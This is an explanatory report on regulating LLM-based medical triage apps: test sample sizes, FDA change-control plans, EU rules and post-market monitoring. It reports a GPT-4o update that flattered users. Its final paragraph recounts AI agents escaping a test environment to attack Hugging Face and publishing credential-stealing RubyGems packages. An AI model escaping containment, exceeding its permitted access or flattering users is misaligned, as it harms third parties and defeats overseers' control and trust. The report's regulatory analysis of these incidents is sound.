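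Whether an app passes could depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a panel of doctors would miss 0.5% of the triage app's emergencies, while patients deciding alone would miss 10%. An app that missed 1% would miss twice as many as the doctors but a tenth as many as the patients. Comparison with patients alone seems more realistic for people who would otherwise have searched the internet, but it would make the app look too good for those who would have phoned a nurse. A maker should therefore find out what its users would have done without the product, and the FDA should agree to the comparison before the test begins.

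### How many emergencies a test needs

The FDA has not decided how large these tests should be, and Lenz expects sample size and statistical analysis to be the main challenge. The calculation is simple for a test that allows no misses. Let p be the highest acceptable miss rate and n the number of emergencies in the test. An app with a true miss rate of p would get through all n without a miss with probability (1 − p)^n. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below p, the maker needs enough cases to make this probability 5% or less:

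(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

A miss rate limit of 1% requires 299 test cases, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The number of cases is roughly 3 divided by the limit, so a limit ten times stricter requires about ten times as many cases.

The better version of the triage app misses exactly 1% of emergencies, and it would pass the 299-case test only 5% of the time. That is how the test should work, since the app isn't below the limit. But the test also fails many good products. An app that missed only 0.5% of emergencies would pass 22% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few misses gives the same protection against bad apps and treats good ones more fairly:

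| Misses allowed | Emergencies in the test | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1% | If it is 0.5% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 473 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 5% | 57% | More than 99% |

A maker that wants to prove a rate below 1% must therefore build an app with a much lower rate than that, or pay for a very large test. It might also be tempted to repeat a small test until the app passes. An app that missed exactly 1% of cases would have a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts, each on a fresh set of 299 cases. A regulator would need to know about every attempt, including the failures.

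An overall result is also weak evidence about small groups of patients. If 30 of the 299 emergencies involved children and the app missed none, the maker could be 95% confident only that the app's miss rate for children was below about 9.5%. To show with the same confidence that the rate was below 1%, the maker would need to test the app on 299 emergencies involving children, with no misses.

UpDoc's design is much easier to test because it sets doses with fixed rules. If the rules give the right dose for a set of data once, they will do so every time, so a modest number of well-chosen cases can cover them. The company's change plan requires a 100% pass rate, which is sensible for such rules. For a language model, 100 passes out of 100 would rule out only failure rates above about 3%.

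Somebody also has to grade the answers, and model graders could make large tests affordable. Innolitics suggests that experts could label 1,000 reports by hand and use them to train a model to judge another 9,000. It has also proposed auditing such graders and requiring a score above 95%. That is a loose standard for measuring a 1% miss rate. A grader that wrongly marked 5% of good answers as misses would report about 15 misses in 299 emergencies, even if the app had made none. Doctors could quickly recheck those 15. Accepting a bad answer is more dangerous. If the grader, like the app's model, misread "an elephant is sitting on my chest" as a joke, it would accept the bad advice and no doctor would look at it. For a few hundred emergencies, doctors should probably grade every conversation and leave the far more numerous routine ones to model graders.

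### Why test cases must resemble real conversations

The calculation assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the emergencies the app will handle. If they aren't, a larger test may only increase the maker's confidence in the wrong answer.

The worse version of the triage app misses 70 of its 2,000 monthly emergencies. Suppose all 70 come from the 200 patients a month who describe their symptoms in unusual words. A test made up of plainly worded emergencies would include no cases like theirs, so the app would pass whether the test had 299 cases or 2,995. A realistic set of 299 cases would include about 30 unusual descriptions. The app would miss about ten of them and fail.

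Apart from their wording, test cases can be too easy because they include important details that patients often leave out, as people did in the Oxford study. A doctor writing a test case usually includes these details because they know which ones matter. The cases must also cover separate medical problems. If a maker wrote each of 30 emergencies in ten different ways, it would have 300 conversations but only 30 medical problems, and the calculation would greatly overstate what the test had shown.

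Simulated patients are cheap and can hold any number of conversations. But WSGR notes that the FDA asks how makers should account for differences between artificial and real data. Test cases written by a language model may lean towards the textbook descriptions that the app's model already handles well. Simulations are better for finding failures than for estimating how often they happen. If one simulated patient in a thousand exposes a dangerous reply, the maker has found a problem, even without knowing how common such patients are.

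To measure how often the triage app misses emergencies, its maker needs real conversations, which it doesn't have before release. It could run a limited trial in which a nurse read every conversation before the patient received any advice. Since 2% of conversations are emergencies, the maker would need about 15,000 conversations to collect 300 emergencies. The nurse would have to read them all, because the missed emergencies would be among the conversations the app hadn't marked as urgent. At five minutes each, this would take about 1,250 hours. Someone would also have to follow up with the patients to find any emergencies that both the app and the nurse had missed.

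The same trial would supply about 14,700 conversations that weren't emergencies. The maker would need those as well, because an app that told everyone to go to hospital would pass any test made up only of emergencies.

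## Controlling changes to the model and the wrapper

A test before release covers one version of a product. The triage app's maker will later want to correct mistakes, add languages and adopt better models, and any of these changes could make the test results out of date. The company that supplies the model may also change it without asking. A regulator has to decide which changes a maker may simply record and which need review first.

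### When a change needs a new submission

Under FDA rules, the maker of a 510(k)-cleared device needs a new clearance before it makes a major change to the intended use, or any other change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device". For devices with premarket approval, a broader test covers any change that affects safety or effectiveness. The maker first judges for itself whether a change needs a submission. If it decides that none is needed, it must still approve and document the change in its quality system. If it wrongly skips a submission, the device becomes "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, as the FDA warned UpDoc's maker in its clearance letter, and the company can no longer lawfully sell it.

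This rule suits products that rarely change. Retraining an AI model can alter every output, so each new version might need its own submission. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez et al., 2025) reports that the median review time for AI devices authorised in 2024 was 151 days for a 510(k) and 372 days for a De Novo request. A maker that improved its model every three months would have the next version ready before it received a decision on the previous one.

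A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) like UpDoc's can avoid this delay. Congress gave such plans a legal basis in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the device statute. If the FDA authorises a plan along with the device, changes consistent with the plan need no new submission. The device must keep its intended use, and a 510(k) device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate. Section 515C also requires competitors that cite the device as their own predicate to compare their products with the version the FDA reviewed, not one the maker has since changed under its plan.

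### The three parts of a change plan

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into a description of modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The August 2025 reissue keeps the same three parts.

The description lists each planned change. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The maker should also state how often it expects to update the device, whether updates will be automatic, and whether every customer will get the same version.

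One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. Its maker can extend it to more smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. A version for heat-sensing cameras would need a new submission. So would a version that advised patients directly, because the plan does not address the risks of patients using it.

The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test each new version and deliver it to users. The maker must keep test data separate from training data and set the pass marks in advance. It should compare each new version with the original as well as the previous version, to prevent a gradual decline. If the triage app's maker compared each version only with the last one and tolerated a rise of 0.2 percentage points in the miss rate each time, five updates could take the rate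 from 1% to 2%. When a version fails for reasons connected with the plan, the maker records the failure and does not release that version.

In the impact assessment, the maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, then considers how the changes affect one another. For example, the triage app might pass its tests with either change alone: asking patients fewer questions, or limiting the model's answer to a one-letter urgency code. With both changes, the model might have too little information and no way to express doubt.

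The FDA expects makers to follow their plans closely. In another of its examples, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings, as planned, but has to use a different reference standard (the source of the correct answers) from the one in its protocol, so it needs a new submission. In a third, a company retrains a hospital monitor and finds that it can now predict when a patient will become unstable, rather than only detect instability. The company can't add a claim about prediction under its plan, which contains no method for testing predictions.

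*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update made under a plan. The update was to Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets for sensitivity and specificity as the original. The maker also kept each patient's data in a single dataset and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

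The triage app fits this framework less well. The FDA wrote its guidance mainly for makers that train their own models, and it recommends that they describe the model, the retraining method and the reasons for any change in architecture. The triage app runs on another company's model, so its maker knows none of this about the next version. The maker could still specify the tests that a new version must pass. The FDA could reasonably accept such a plan for new versions of the same model, where the maker has some evidence of how they differ, and require a new submission if the maker switches to a different developer's model.

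### European rules on changes

Under the EU AI Act, a change to a high-risk system is a "substantial modification" if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. The system then needs a new assessment. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes that the maker planned and documented at the start do not count.

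González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, conclude that the American and European approaches follow the same concept. That is true of the AI Act, but a medical device in the EU must also comply with the Medical Device Regulation, which as adopted in 2017 has no equivalent of section 515C. If a notified body (a private organisation that certifies devices in the EU) has approved a device's technical documentation, it must also approve changes that could affect the device's safety or performance. A planned change could therefore avoid a new assessment under the AI Act but still need approval under the Medical Device Regulation.

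The phrase "significant change" has a narrower role in EU device law. Devices certified under the older directives can stay on sale for a transitional period, but only if their makers don't significantly change the design or intended purpose. EU guidance generally treats a new algorithm as significant and correcting an error as insignificant. The maker of an older AI device therefore has a strong reason not to improve the model. Doing so could end the device's transitional status, and the maker might then have to wait a long time for a new certificate. González and colleagues cite a July 2023 count in which only seven of 35 notified bodies offered an audit within a year.

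The Act defines a substantial modification by its effect on the system, regardless of who makes it. An unannounced update by the model's developer could therefore be a substantial modification of the triage app, even if the app's maker had changed nothing. Under the Act, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the duties of its provider, but it is unclear whether this would apply to a developer that only updated its own model.

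### How often makers update their devices

Until recently, public records showed few changes to AI devices after clearance. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) linked 567 FDA authorisations up to July 2023 to 416 separate devices. They counted an authorisation as an update if its predicate was an AI device from the same manufacturer with the same product code. Of the 416 devices, 101 had at least one update, but manufacturers reported retraining on new data for only six. The most common change, in 55 devices, was a new task, such as detecting fractures in the ankle as well as the wrist. Manufacturers did not explain the model changes in another 22 devices.

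The median time from one authorisation to the next was 17 months. After adjusting for newer devices, which had had less time to change, Wu and colleagues estimated that 20% of devices receive an update within two years and about 35% within seven. Their method misses any change that a maker recorded only in its quality system, so these figures undercount all software changes but are a better guide to those that needed FDA review. Retraining was rare, which suggests that makers had more to gain from advertising a new feature than from improving an old one.

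Wu and colleagues also showed why retraining needs careful testing. They trained models to detect a collapsed lung on X-rays from one of three hospitals and measured performance by AUC, on which 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Further training on 5,000 images from a second hospital raised the AUC there by an average of 0.075 but lowered it at the original hospital by an average of 0.176. A maker that tested the update only at the second hospital would have missed that decline.

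The data end before many devices had PCCPs. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, counted more than twice as many AI device authorisations by July 2025. Of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024, Almarie and colleagues found that 28 (16.7%) had a PCCP, and more than half of those were in radiology. A PCCP shows only that a maker wanted the option of changing its device, so this figure doesn't measure how many makers have used their plans.

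### When the model developer makes the change

Section 515C and the FDA's guidance assume that the maker decides when its device changes. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA recognises that a foundation model's developer may decide instead. According to Arnold & Porter, the agency is considering responses ranging from a record in the maker's quality system to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation works only if the maker can delay the change.

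OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a well-documented example of how quickly a model can change. The version released in ChatGPT on 25 April flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI added a temporary correction to the system prompt on 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in May that the update had done well in its standard tests and in small user trials. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and decided to release the update.

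A change like this could be dangerous in the triage app. Someone with chest pain might write that it is surely just heartburn, and a model that had become more agreeable might agree. The maker's tests would catch the problem only if they included patients who suggest a harmless explanation for a serious symptom.

The maker would also have had very little time. The app handles about 200 emergencies in three days. If the update had doubled the miss rate, the app would have missed about four of them instead of two, and nobody could have distinguished that increase from chance.

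The update would not have affected every product built on GPT-4o. OpenAI also sold software companies dated versions, which did not change. A company that had instead chosen the version that followed ChatGPT would have received the update automatically, and patients using its product would have been exposed to it.

Developers also retire models. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on the day it launched GPT-5, then restored it for paying users within days after complaints. Software companies could still use the model through OpenAI's API. If a medical product suddenly lost access to its model, the maker would have to choose between using an untested model and offering no service.

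### Testing an update

Suppose an update doubles the triage app's miss rate from 1% to 2%, or from 20 missed emergencies a month to 40. The model's own miss rate may have doubled from 5% to 10%, with the nurse rule still catching 80% of the misses. Or the model may still miss 5% of emergencies, but the rule catches only 60% of those misses because they are of a different kind, so the app misses 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%. In the second case, the developer could truthfully report that its model was no worse at triage.

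To find the doubling, the maker could test the old and new versions on separate samples of emergencies. It might accept a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and want an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. If p₁ and p₂ are the old and new miss rates, the number of emergencies needed for each version is

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The two numbers in the first bracket come from the normal curve and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With miss rates of 1% and 2%, n is 6.185 × 0.0295 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,825, so the maker would need 3,650 emergencies across both versions. With only 299 for each version, the fewest that could show a miss rate below 1%, it would have roughly a one in four chance of detecting the doubling.

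The maker can usually manage with fewer if both versions answer the same cases. Cases that both versions get right, or both get wrong, then reveal nothing about which is better. The number needed depends on how often the two disagree:

| Overlap between the two versions' misses | Emergencies needed |
|---|---|
| The new version misses everything the old one missed, and as many again | About 620 |
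| The new version misses half of what the old one missed, plus other cases | About 1,235 |
| The two versions' misses are unrelated | About 1,830 |

These figures are approximate, and an exact test would need slightly more cases in the first row. When the two versions' misses are unrelated, each version has to answer about as many cases as it would with separate samples, but the maker needs only half as many cases in total because both versions answer the same ones. A language model's misses could easily be partly unrelated, because the model may answer the same message differently on two occasions even without an update. Running each case several times would make the comparison more reliable.

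A small test will rarely find a significant difference, so finding none is weak evidence that an update is safe. In the FDA's example of the hospital monitor, the maker has to show that sensitivity has not fallen by more than a margin set in advance. For the triage app, the maker would have to rule out an increase of, say, one percentage point. If the true rate had stayed at 1%, this would take about 1,225 emergencies per version, with separate samples and the same error rates as before. Ruling out an increase of half a point would take about 4,900. Under this approach, a maker that runs too small a test will probably not get its update approved, so it has a reason to run a large one.

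Model graders could reduce the cost, but a maker that also uses them to choose the update may end up with one that suits the grader rather than patients. This could happen if it tries 20 system prompts and keeps the one that a grader scores highest. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no validation thresholds for such graders, and proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any change that a grader has selected. For the triage app, doctors could grade cases that the maker had not used to compare prompts.

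### Keeping a tested version in use

The simplest way for a maker to protect against unexpected changes is to contract for a fixed version of the model. The contract should cover the developer's filters and hidden instructions as well as the weights. The maker can then test a new version while patients keep using the old one. But a fixed version also keeps its faults, and its medical knowledge goes out of date. González and colleagues argue that the cost of re-approval has already kept obsolete systems in use for too long. A maker should therefore have to review its choice of version regularly.

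A fixed version lasts only until the developer withdraws it, so the maker also needs notice. In 2025 Anthropic promised in its documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That might be enough for a maker whose authorised plan covered the replacement. Without such a plan, the maker would have to test the new model, prepare a submission and wait for a decision, and the median 510(k) review alone took two and a half times as long as the notice period. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate now for fixed versions and notice of changes.

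Notice doesn't help if the developer considers a change too minor to announce. In 2024 Innolitics proposed to the FDA that a maker could repeat a performance test every night to catch unexpected changes by a cloud provider. Nightly testing would also address a gap Lenz identifies in the FDA's quality rules, which require new verification after a design change but may not require it when performance declines gradually.

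A nightly test can find large failures quickly. If the triage app's miss rate rose from 1% to 10%, it would miss about 30 of 299 test emergencies instead of three. Smaller changes are much harder to find without false alarms. A nightly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm would produce about 18 a year. Reducing that chance to 0.1% would mean about one false alarm every three years, but the maker would need about 4,560 emergencies per version to detect a rise in the miss rate from 1% to 2%. The maker would do better to run a small test every night and a full one whenever the small test fails or the developer announces a change.

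The maker also needs a fallback for when a test fails. The app could switch within minutes to a second model, preferably from another developer, that the maker has already tested with the same wrapper and included in its submission. This would nearly double the cost of testing, and the second model might be worse, but it would also protect patients during an outage. Sending every conversation to nurses is realistic only for a short time, since the app handles more than 3,000 a day.

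Lawmakers could also require developers to keep old versions available for a fixed period after giving notice. A year would cover the median 510(k) review and leave about seven months for testing and preparation. Developers would have to reserve hardware for models with few remaining customers, and might have to keep offering a version with a known security weakness. The law could allow exceptions for serious faults and let developers charge for the extra time. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. Anthropic could use those weights to restore an old model, but the promise does not oblige it to keep offering the model to customers.

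Of these remedies, a duty to keep old versions available would help small makers most, because they can't negotiate the same terms as a large device company. But this duty would apply to the model's developer, so a law that regulated only finished products could not create it.

### Which wrapper changes need the same scrutiny

Arnold & Porter's account of the discussion paper lists prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails among the parts of a generative device that may change. The FDA asks which changes makers could handle within their own quality systems. Regulators should judge a change by whether it alters what the model receives, the form of its answer, what happens to that answer or what the product can do. The size of a change in the code is a poor guide to its effect, since a few sentences in a system prompt had large effects in the experiments by Litvak and by Cartagena and Teixeira.

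| Change to the triage app | Possible effect | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| New colours on the chat screen | Little effect on advice, if the text stays readable | Ordinary software tests and a record |
| New sentence in the system prompt | Could alter any reply | Full test on emergencies and other conversations |
| One-letter urgency code | Could make some models miss emergencies | Full test |
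| New medical documents for the model to consult | Could alter advice on the conditions they cover, or distract the model from others | Full test for those conditions and a smaller one for the rest |
| Symptom removed from the nurse rule | More of the model's mistakes could reach patients | Check of the rule, then a full test of the app |
| Spanish version | Existing tests provide little evidence about it | New set of emergencies in Spanish |
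| Tool that calls an ambulance | The app would act as well as advise | New submission |

Most of these changes could go into a change plan. The ambulance tool is different because it would move the app along the FDA's scale of independence, and the original reviewers would not have considered the harm from needless calls.

Requiring a full test for every new sentence would discourage makers from correcting small faults. They could instead combine several changes in a monthly release and test them together. But an improvement in one part of the app could then hide damage in another, so makers should also compare results for each type of emergency. If the combined release failed, they would have to test the changes separately to find the cause.

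Some faults need fixing before the next monthly release. If the maker found that a new prompt was making the app miss heart attacks, it could write another prompt to correct it, as OpenAI did on 27 April, but the new wording would be untested too. Returning to the previous version is usually safer, because the maker already has evidence for it. Under FDA guidance on software changes, restoring a device to its most recently cleared specification generally doesn't require a new 510(k). The maker can restore the previous version only if it has kept the old wrapper and the developer still offers the model that went with it.

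## Monitoring systems in use

Tests before release and after updates show how a product handles cases its maker has collected, but they can't show what happens to the patients who use it afterwards. Device law relies mainly on people to notice and report harm to those patients.

### From a harmful event to a recall

Suppose the triage app tells a man who is having a heart attack to rest at home, and he reaches hospital hours later with lasting damage. If the hospital suspects the app contributed, it has ten working days to report the injury to the app's maker. If he dies, the hospital must also report it to the FDA. Patients and individual doctors can report to the FDA but don't have to.

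*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) explains that makers must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Poor design, bad labelling and user error can all contribute to a reportable event. Makers normally have 30 days to report, but only five working days if they have to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public.

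The FDA keeps these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), which sorts them into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The maker must also investigate. If it corrects or withdraws the product to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days. Either action can count as a recall, so updating the triage app's nurse rule might be one. Makers start nearly all recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one.

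The FDA also has some power to demand data before anyone reports harm. Under section 522 of the device statute, it can order a maker to study a device already on the market. But in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance*, a paper from the US think tank Paragon Health Institute, Coleman and Pencina (2025) write that the agency considers this authority limited and lacks the resources to use it much more widely.

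### AI devices in the FDA's records

Babic and colleagues linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports filed between 2010 and 2023 in MAUDE, the FDA's database of medical device problems. Two products accounted for 594 of the reports: a laboratory system that identifies microorganisms and an app that measures blood glucose. These products aren't necessarily the most dangerous, since their makers may report more diligently than others. MAUDE also doesn't record how often people use each device, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it.

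None of the reports gave the location of the event, 32% had no date and 30% omitted the reporter's occupation. Among reports on devices in general, 22% had no date and 13% omitted the occupation. A missing date matters more for software that changes often, because an investigator may need the date to work out which version was running.

The categories can also be misleading. MAUDE contained two reports of deaths linked to AI devices. Both people had used the glucose app, but neither report attributed the death to it. In another case, a heart scan analysis wrongly gave a patient a negative result. The maker reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts.

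Recalls are another source of information about the same devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), after a median of 458 days. The most common problem, recorded for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, was that people had not used the device as its maker expected. This supports the case for examining how people and software work together.

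Makers recalled 7.8% of the devices that had no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those that had one. The difference was less certain once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other characteristics. Devices whose public records didn't show whether a study existed had an estimated recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no real difference.

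Ren and colleagues found no matching report in MAUDE and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched for 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They matched by name, so they may have missed some reports. If they didn't, the makers of about half the recalled devices learned of the problem in some other way, such as their own testing.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* gives similar figures for devices cleared by July 2023. Of these, 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had a recall. Both rates were lower than those for other devices cleared through the 510(k) route. AI devices may be safer, or people may be less likely to notice when an AI device fails.

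### The Epic sepsis model

A large failure went unnoticed in a widely used hospital product. Epic, whose software holds patient records for many US hospitals, supplied a model that warned staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The first version used the same fixed formula at every hospital. It had no FDA clearance, so its history isn't a direct test of the FDA's reporting system.

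Independent researchers compared the model's warnings with what happened to patients. In the best-known evaluation, published in 2021, Wong and colleagues used records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients. Across several evaluations, its AUC ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

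Epic released a second version in November 2022. This version trains on local data, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92, a clear improvement. However, performance still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were false alarms. The study recommends that every hospital using the model check it locally.

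Researchers found the first version's weakness by counting its hits and misses among thousands of patients. A single missed case would not have revealed it, because doctors expect any warning system to miss some patients. A small hospital without a research department could have used the same model for years without learning how well it worked there.

### Why reports suit broken parts

When an infusion pump stops, a nurse can see it and an engineer can examine the pump. If the cause is a cracked part, other pumps from the same batch may have the same crack, so a single report can justify a recall.

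A single wrong prediction is hard to interpret. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be working properly, since its estimate left a 20% chance of that result. But if it gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, something is wrong. An investigator needs the results for the whole group to detect this.

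The triage app misses 20 emergencies a month even when it works as designed. After a harmful update it might miss 40, but the extra 20 would look much like the others. The maker would never hear about most of them. A patient who recovers at home may not find out that the advice was wrong, and an emergency doctor may not know that the patient had consulted an app. Babic and colleagues add that doctors who find a triage product unhelpful may just ignore it, since people don't usually think to report that a product isn't useful.

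The legal definition leaves another gap. The maker must report bad advice from the app that contributes to a serious injury, but if the patient ignores the advice and calls an ambulance, the maker has to report the mistake only if it was a malfunction. A maker that advertises a 1% miss rate could argue that missing one emergency in a hundred is not a malfunction, because the app is performing as intended.

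Babic and colleagues propose that makers also send the FDA a quarterly report on major changes to the training data or to the setting in which people use the device, and on any cases in which similar patients received very different results. Regulators could then look for causes of declining performance before injuries accumulated. The triage app's maker could report that a new hospital had begun using the app, but it wouldn't know how the model's training data had changed unless the developer told it.

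The American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to FDA on AI enabled Medical Devices* (2025) suggests adding similar information to the forms for reporting individual events, including whether the patients differ from those in the training data. The maker's periodic report is a better place for that, because a nurse who reports one missed heart attack is unlikely to know it.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring after

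According to Innolitics, the most important question in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper is whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for closer monitoring. When the agency asked for ideas about monitoring a year earlier, it said that fixed tests and studies of past data were not designed to predict how a device would behave in changing conditions, as Ross Law (2025) reported for a trade publication.

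Crowell & Moring lists the three monitoring methods in the 2026 paper. Each would find different problems in the triage app.

| Method | What it could find | What it could overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the original benchmark tests | A model update that makes the app fail cases it used to pass | A change in the patients, since the test cases stay the same |
| Having clinicians review a sample of real conversations | Bad advice and poor questions in actual use | Rare mistakes, unless the sample is very large or well targeted |
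| Watching for drift in the patients, the data or the model | A sudden fall in the share of people the app sends to hospital | Errors that leave such totals unchanged |

Clinicians could review conversations directly, but a random sample would contain very few missed emergencies. Among 1,000 conversations, about 20 would be emergencies, and the app would miss an average of 0.2 of them, or 0.4 if its miss rate doubled. Reviewers would learn more from conversations in which the app advised a patient to stay at home despite a worrying symptom. The hospital could also check which of those patients later came to its emergency department.

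In 2024, Innolitics proposed to the FDA that companies trade premarket studies for monitoring after launch. It argues that a premarket study tests one version on one group of patients, months before launch, and can bankrupt a company before it earns anything. It says monitoring would catch failures that nobody could have predicted, and makers could pay for it out of revenue. Innolitics' clients would save money if the FDA agreed.

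The argument is good on cost and unforeseen failures, but it gives too little weight to patients. A test before sale can find a dangerous fault before anyone relies on the product, whereas monitoring often finds it only afterward. Hospitals may also find a product difficult to give up once they have arranged their staffing around it. However, a software maker can withdraw a bad version from every user within minutes of discovering the fault, which an implant maker cannot do.

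The FDA has considered such an exchange before. Lenz points out that the agency's guidance already allows data collected after sale to answer remaining questions about a device's effectiveness, but says the agency has been reluctant to rely on this in practice. If the FDA does lack the authority to require such monitoring, a De Novo request may partly solve the problem. When the FDA authorises a new type of device this way, it can set special controls for that type, which by statute can include surveillance after sale. If the triage app had no predicate, the FDA could therefore make monitoring a condition of sale.

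Companies, hospitals and patients disagreed about monitoring in more than 100 comments on the FDA's 2025 request, according to MedTech Dive. The lobby group AdvaMed warned against "duplicative or prescriptive new requirements". According to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*, another industry group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that existing quality rules require makers to monitor feedback, handle complaints and correct faults. These duties apply to AI, but a complaint procedure can address only failures that someone reports.

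The same association said models that don't change on their own may not need monitoring after sale. The first Epic model is a strong counterexample because its formula was fixed, yet its accuracy ranged from useless to good depending on where and how researchers tested it.

The American Hospital Association wants the makers of AI systems to monitor them, with requirements that increase with risk. It says that hospitals can't easily find flaws in systems whose workings they can't see, and that many rural hospitals lack the staff to try. A federal rule finalized in 2023 requires companies that sell certified health record software to disclose 31 facts about each predictive AI tool they supply, including how it performs and when they plan to update it. In January 2026 the health department proposed dropping this requirement, which would leave hospitals with even less information. The Regulatory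 Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that hospitals need these disclosures to compare products and audit the ones they use.

Patients who commented wanted the FDA to count other harms besides injuries. Andrea Downing, who leads the patients' rights group the Light Collective, listed extra visits, extra tests and confusion about changes in treatment. The triage app could cause thousands of needless hospital visits without any reports of serious injury.

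To keep costs down, Coleman and Pencina propose monitoring only devices whose outputs are unpredictable and whose mistakes could do real harm. Some of these devices would periodically repeat their original tests, at increasing intervals if the results stayed stable. For devices with unpredictability built into their programming, which would include the triage app, hospitals' record systems would collect errors and poor outcomes. Hospitals using the same device would pool their results in a registry. The FDA would set broad goals, while hospitals, makers and technology companies would run the registry and alert the agency to problems.

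A registry like this would detect far more than MAUDE does, because software would search medical records for bad outcomes instead of relying on people to file reports. Its main weakness is that participation would be voluntary. Coleman and Pencina expect makers to join to avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations, but a maker that suspects its product is unsafe may prefer not to have the evidence collected. Longer intervals between tests are also risky for the triage app, because the model's developer could replace it between tests, and years of stable results from the old model would be weak evidence of how the new one performs.

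For products like the triage app, the FDA should accept less evidence before sale only if the monitoring is compulsory and doesn't depend mainly on voluntary reports. The maker should also agree in advance on the miss rate at which it would suspend the app, and start with a small number of patients.

### Monitoring and incident duties in the EU

The EU AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime. The maker must also report serious incidents to a national authority, generally within 15 days, or within 10 if someone has died. For AI in medical devices, these duties will start in August 2028. The Act leaves most incident reporting for these devices to device law, so their makers will have to report under the Act only when an incident infringes fundamental rights.

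The Medical Device Regulation has similar deadlines for serious incidents. It also requires makers to report a statistically significant rise in less serious incidents or expected side effects if the rise could alter the balance of benefits and risks. This second rule is better suited to catching declining accuracy because it concerns how often incidents happen rather than single events. But the maker still has to detect enough incidents for an increase to be statistically significant.

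The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models ("models with systemic risk") to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems. EU lawmakers wrote the definition before they added rules on models, and never adapted it. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment.

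LawAI's main example is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. If "property" means physical objects, as it seems to in rules on systems, the definition did not cover this attack. OpenAI reported it to the AI Office anyway, but did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The Commission's guidelines count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. LawAI wants the Commission to make clear that the reporting duty covers attacks by models, as well as near misses that reveal a materially greater risk.

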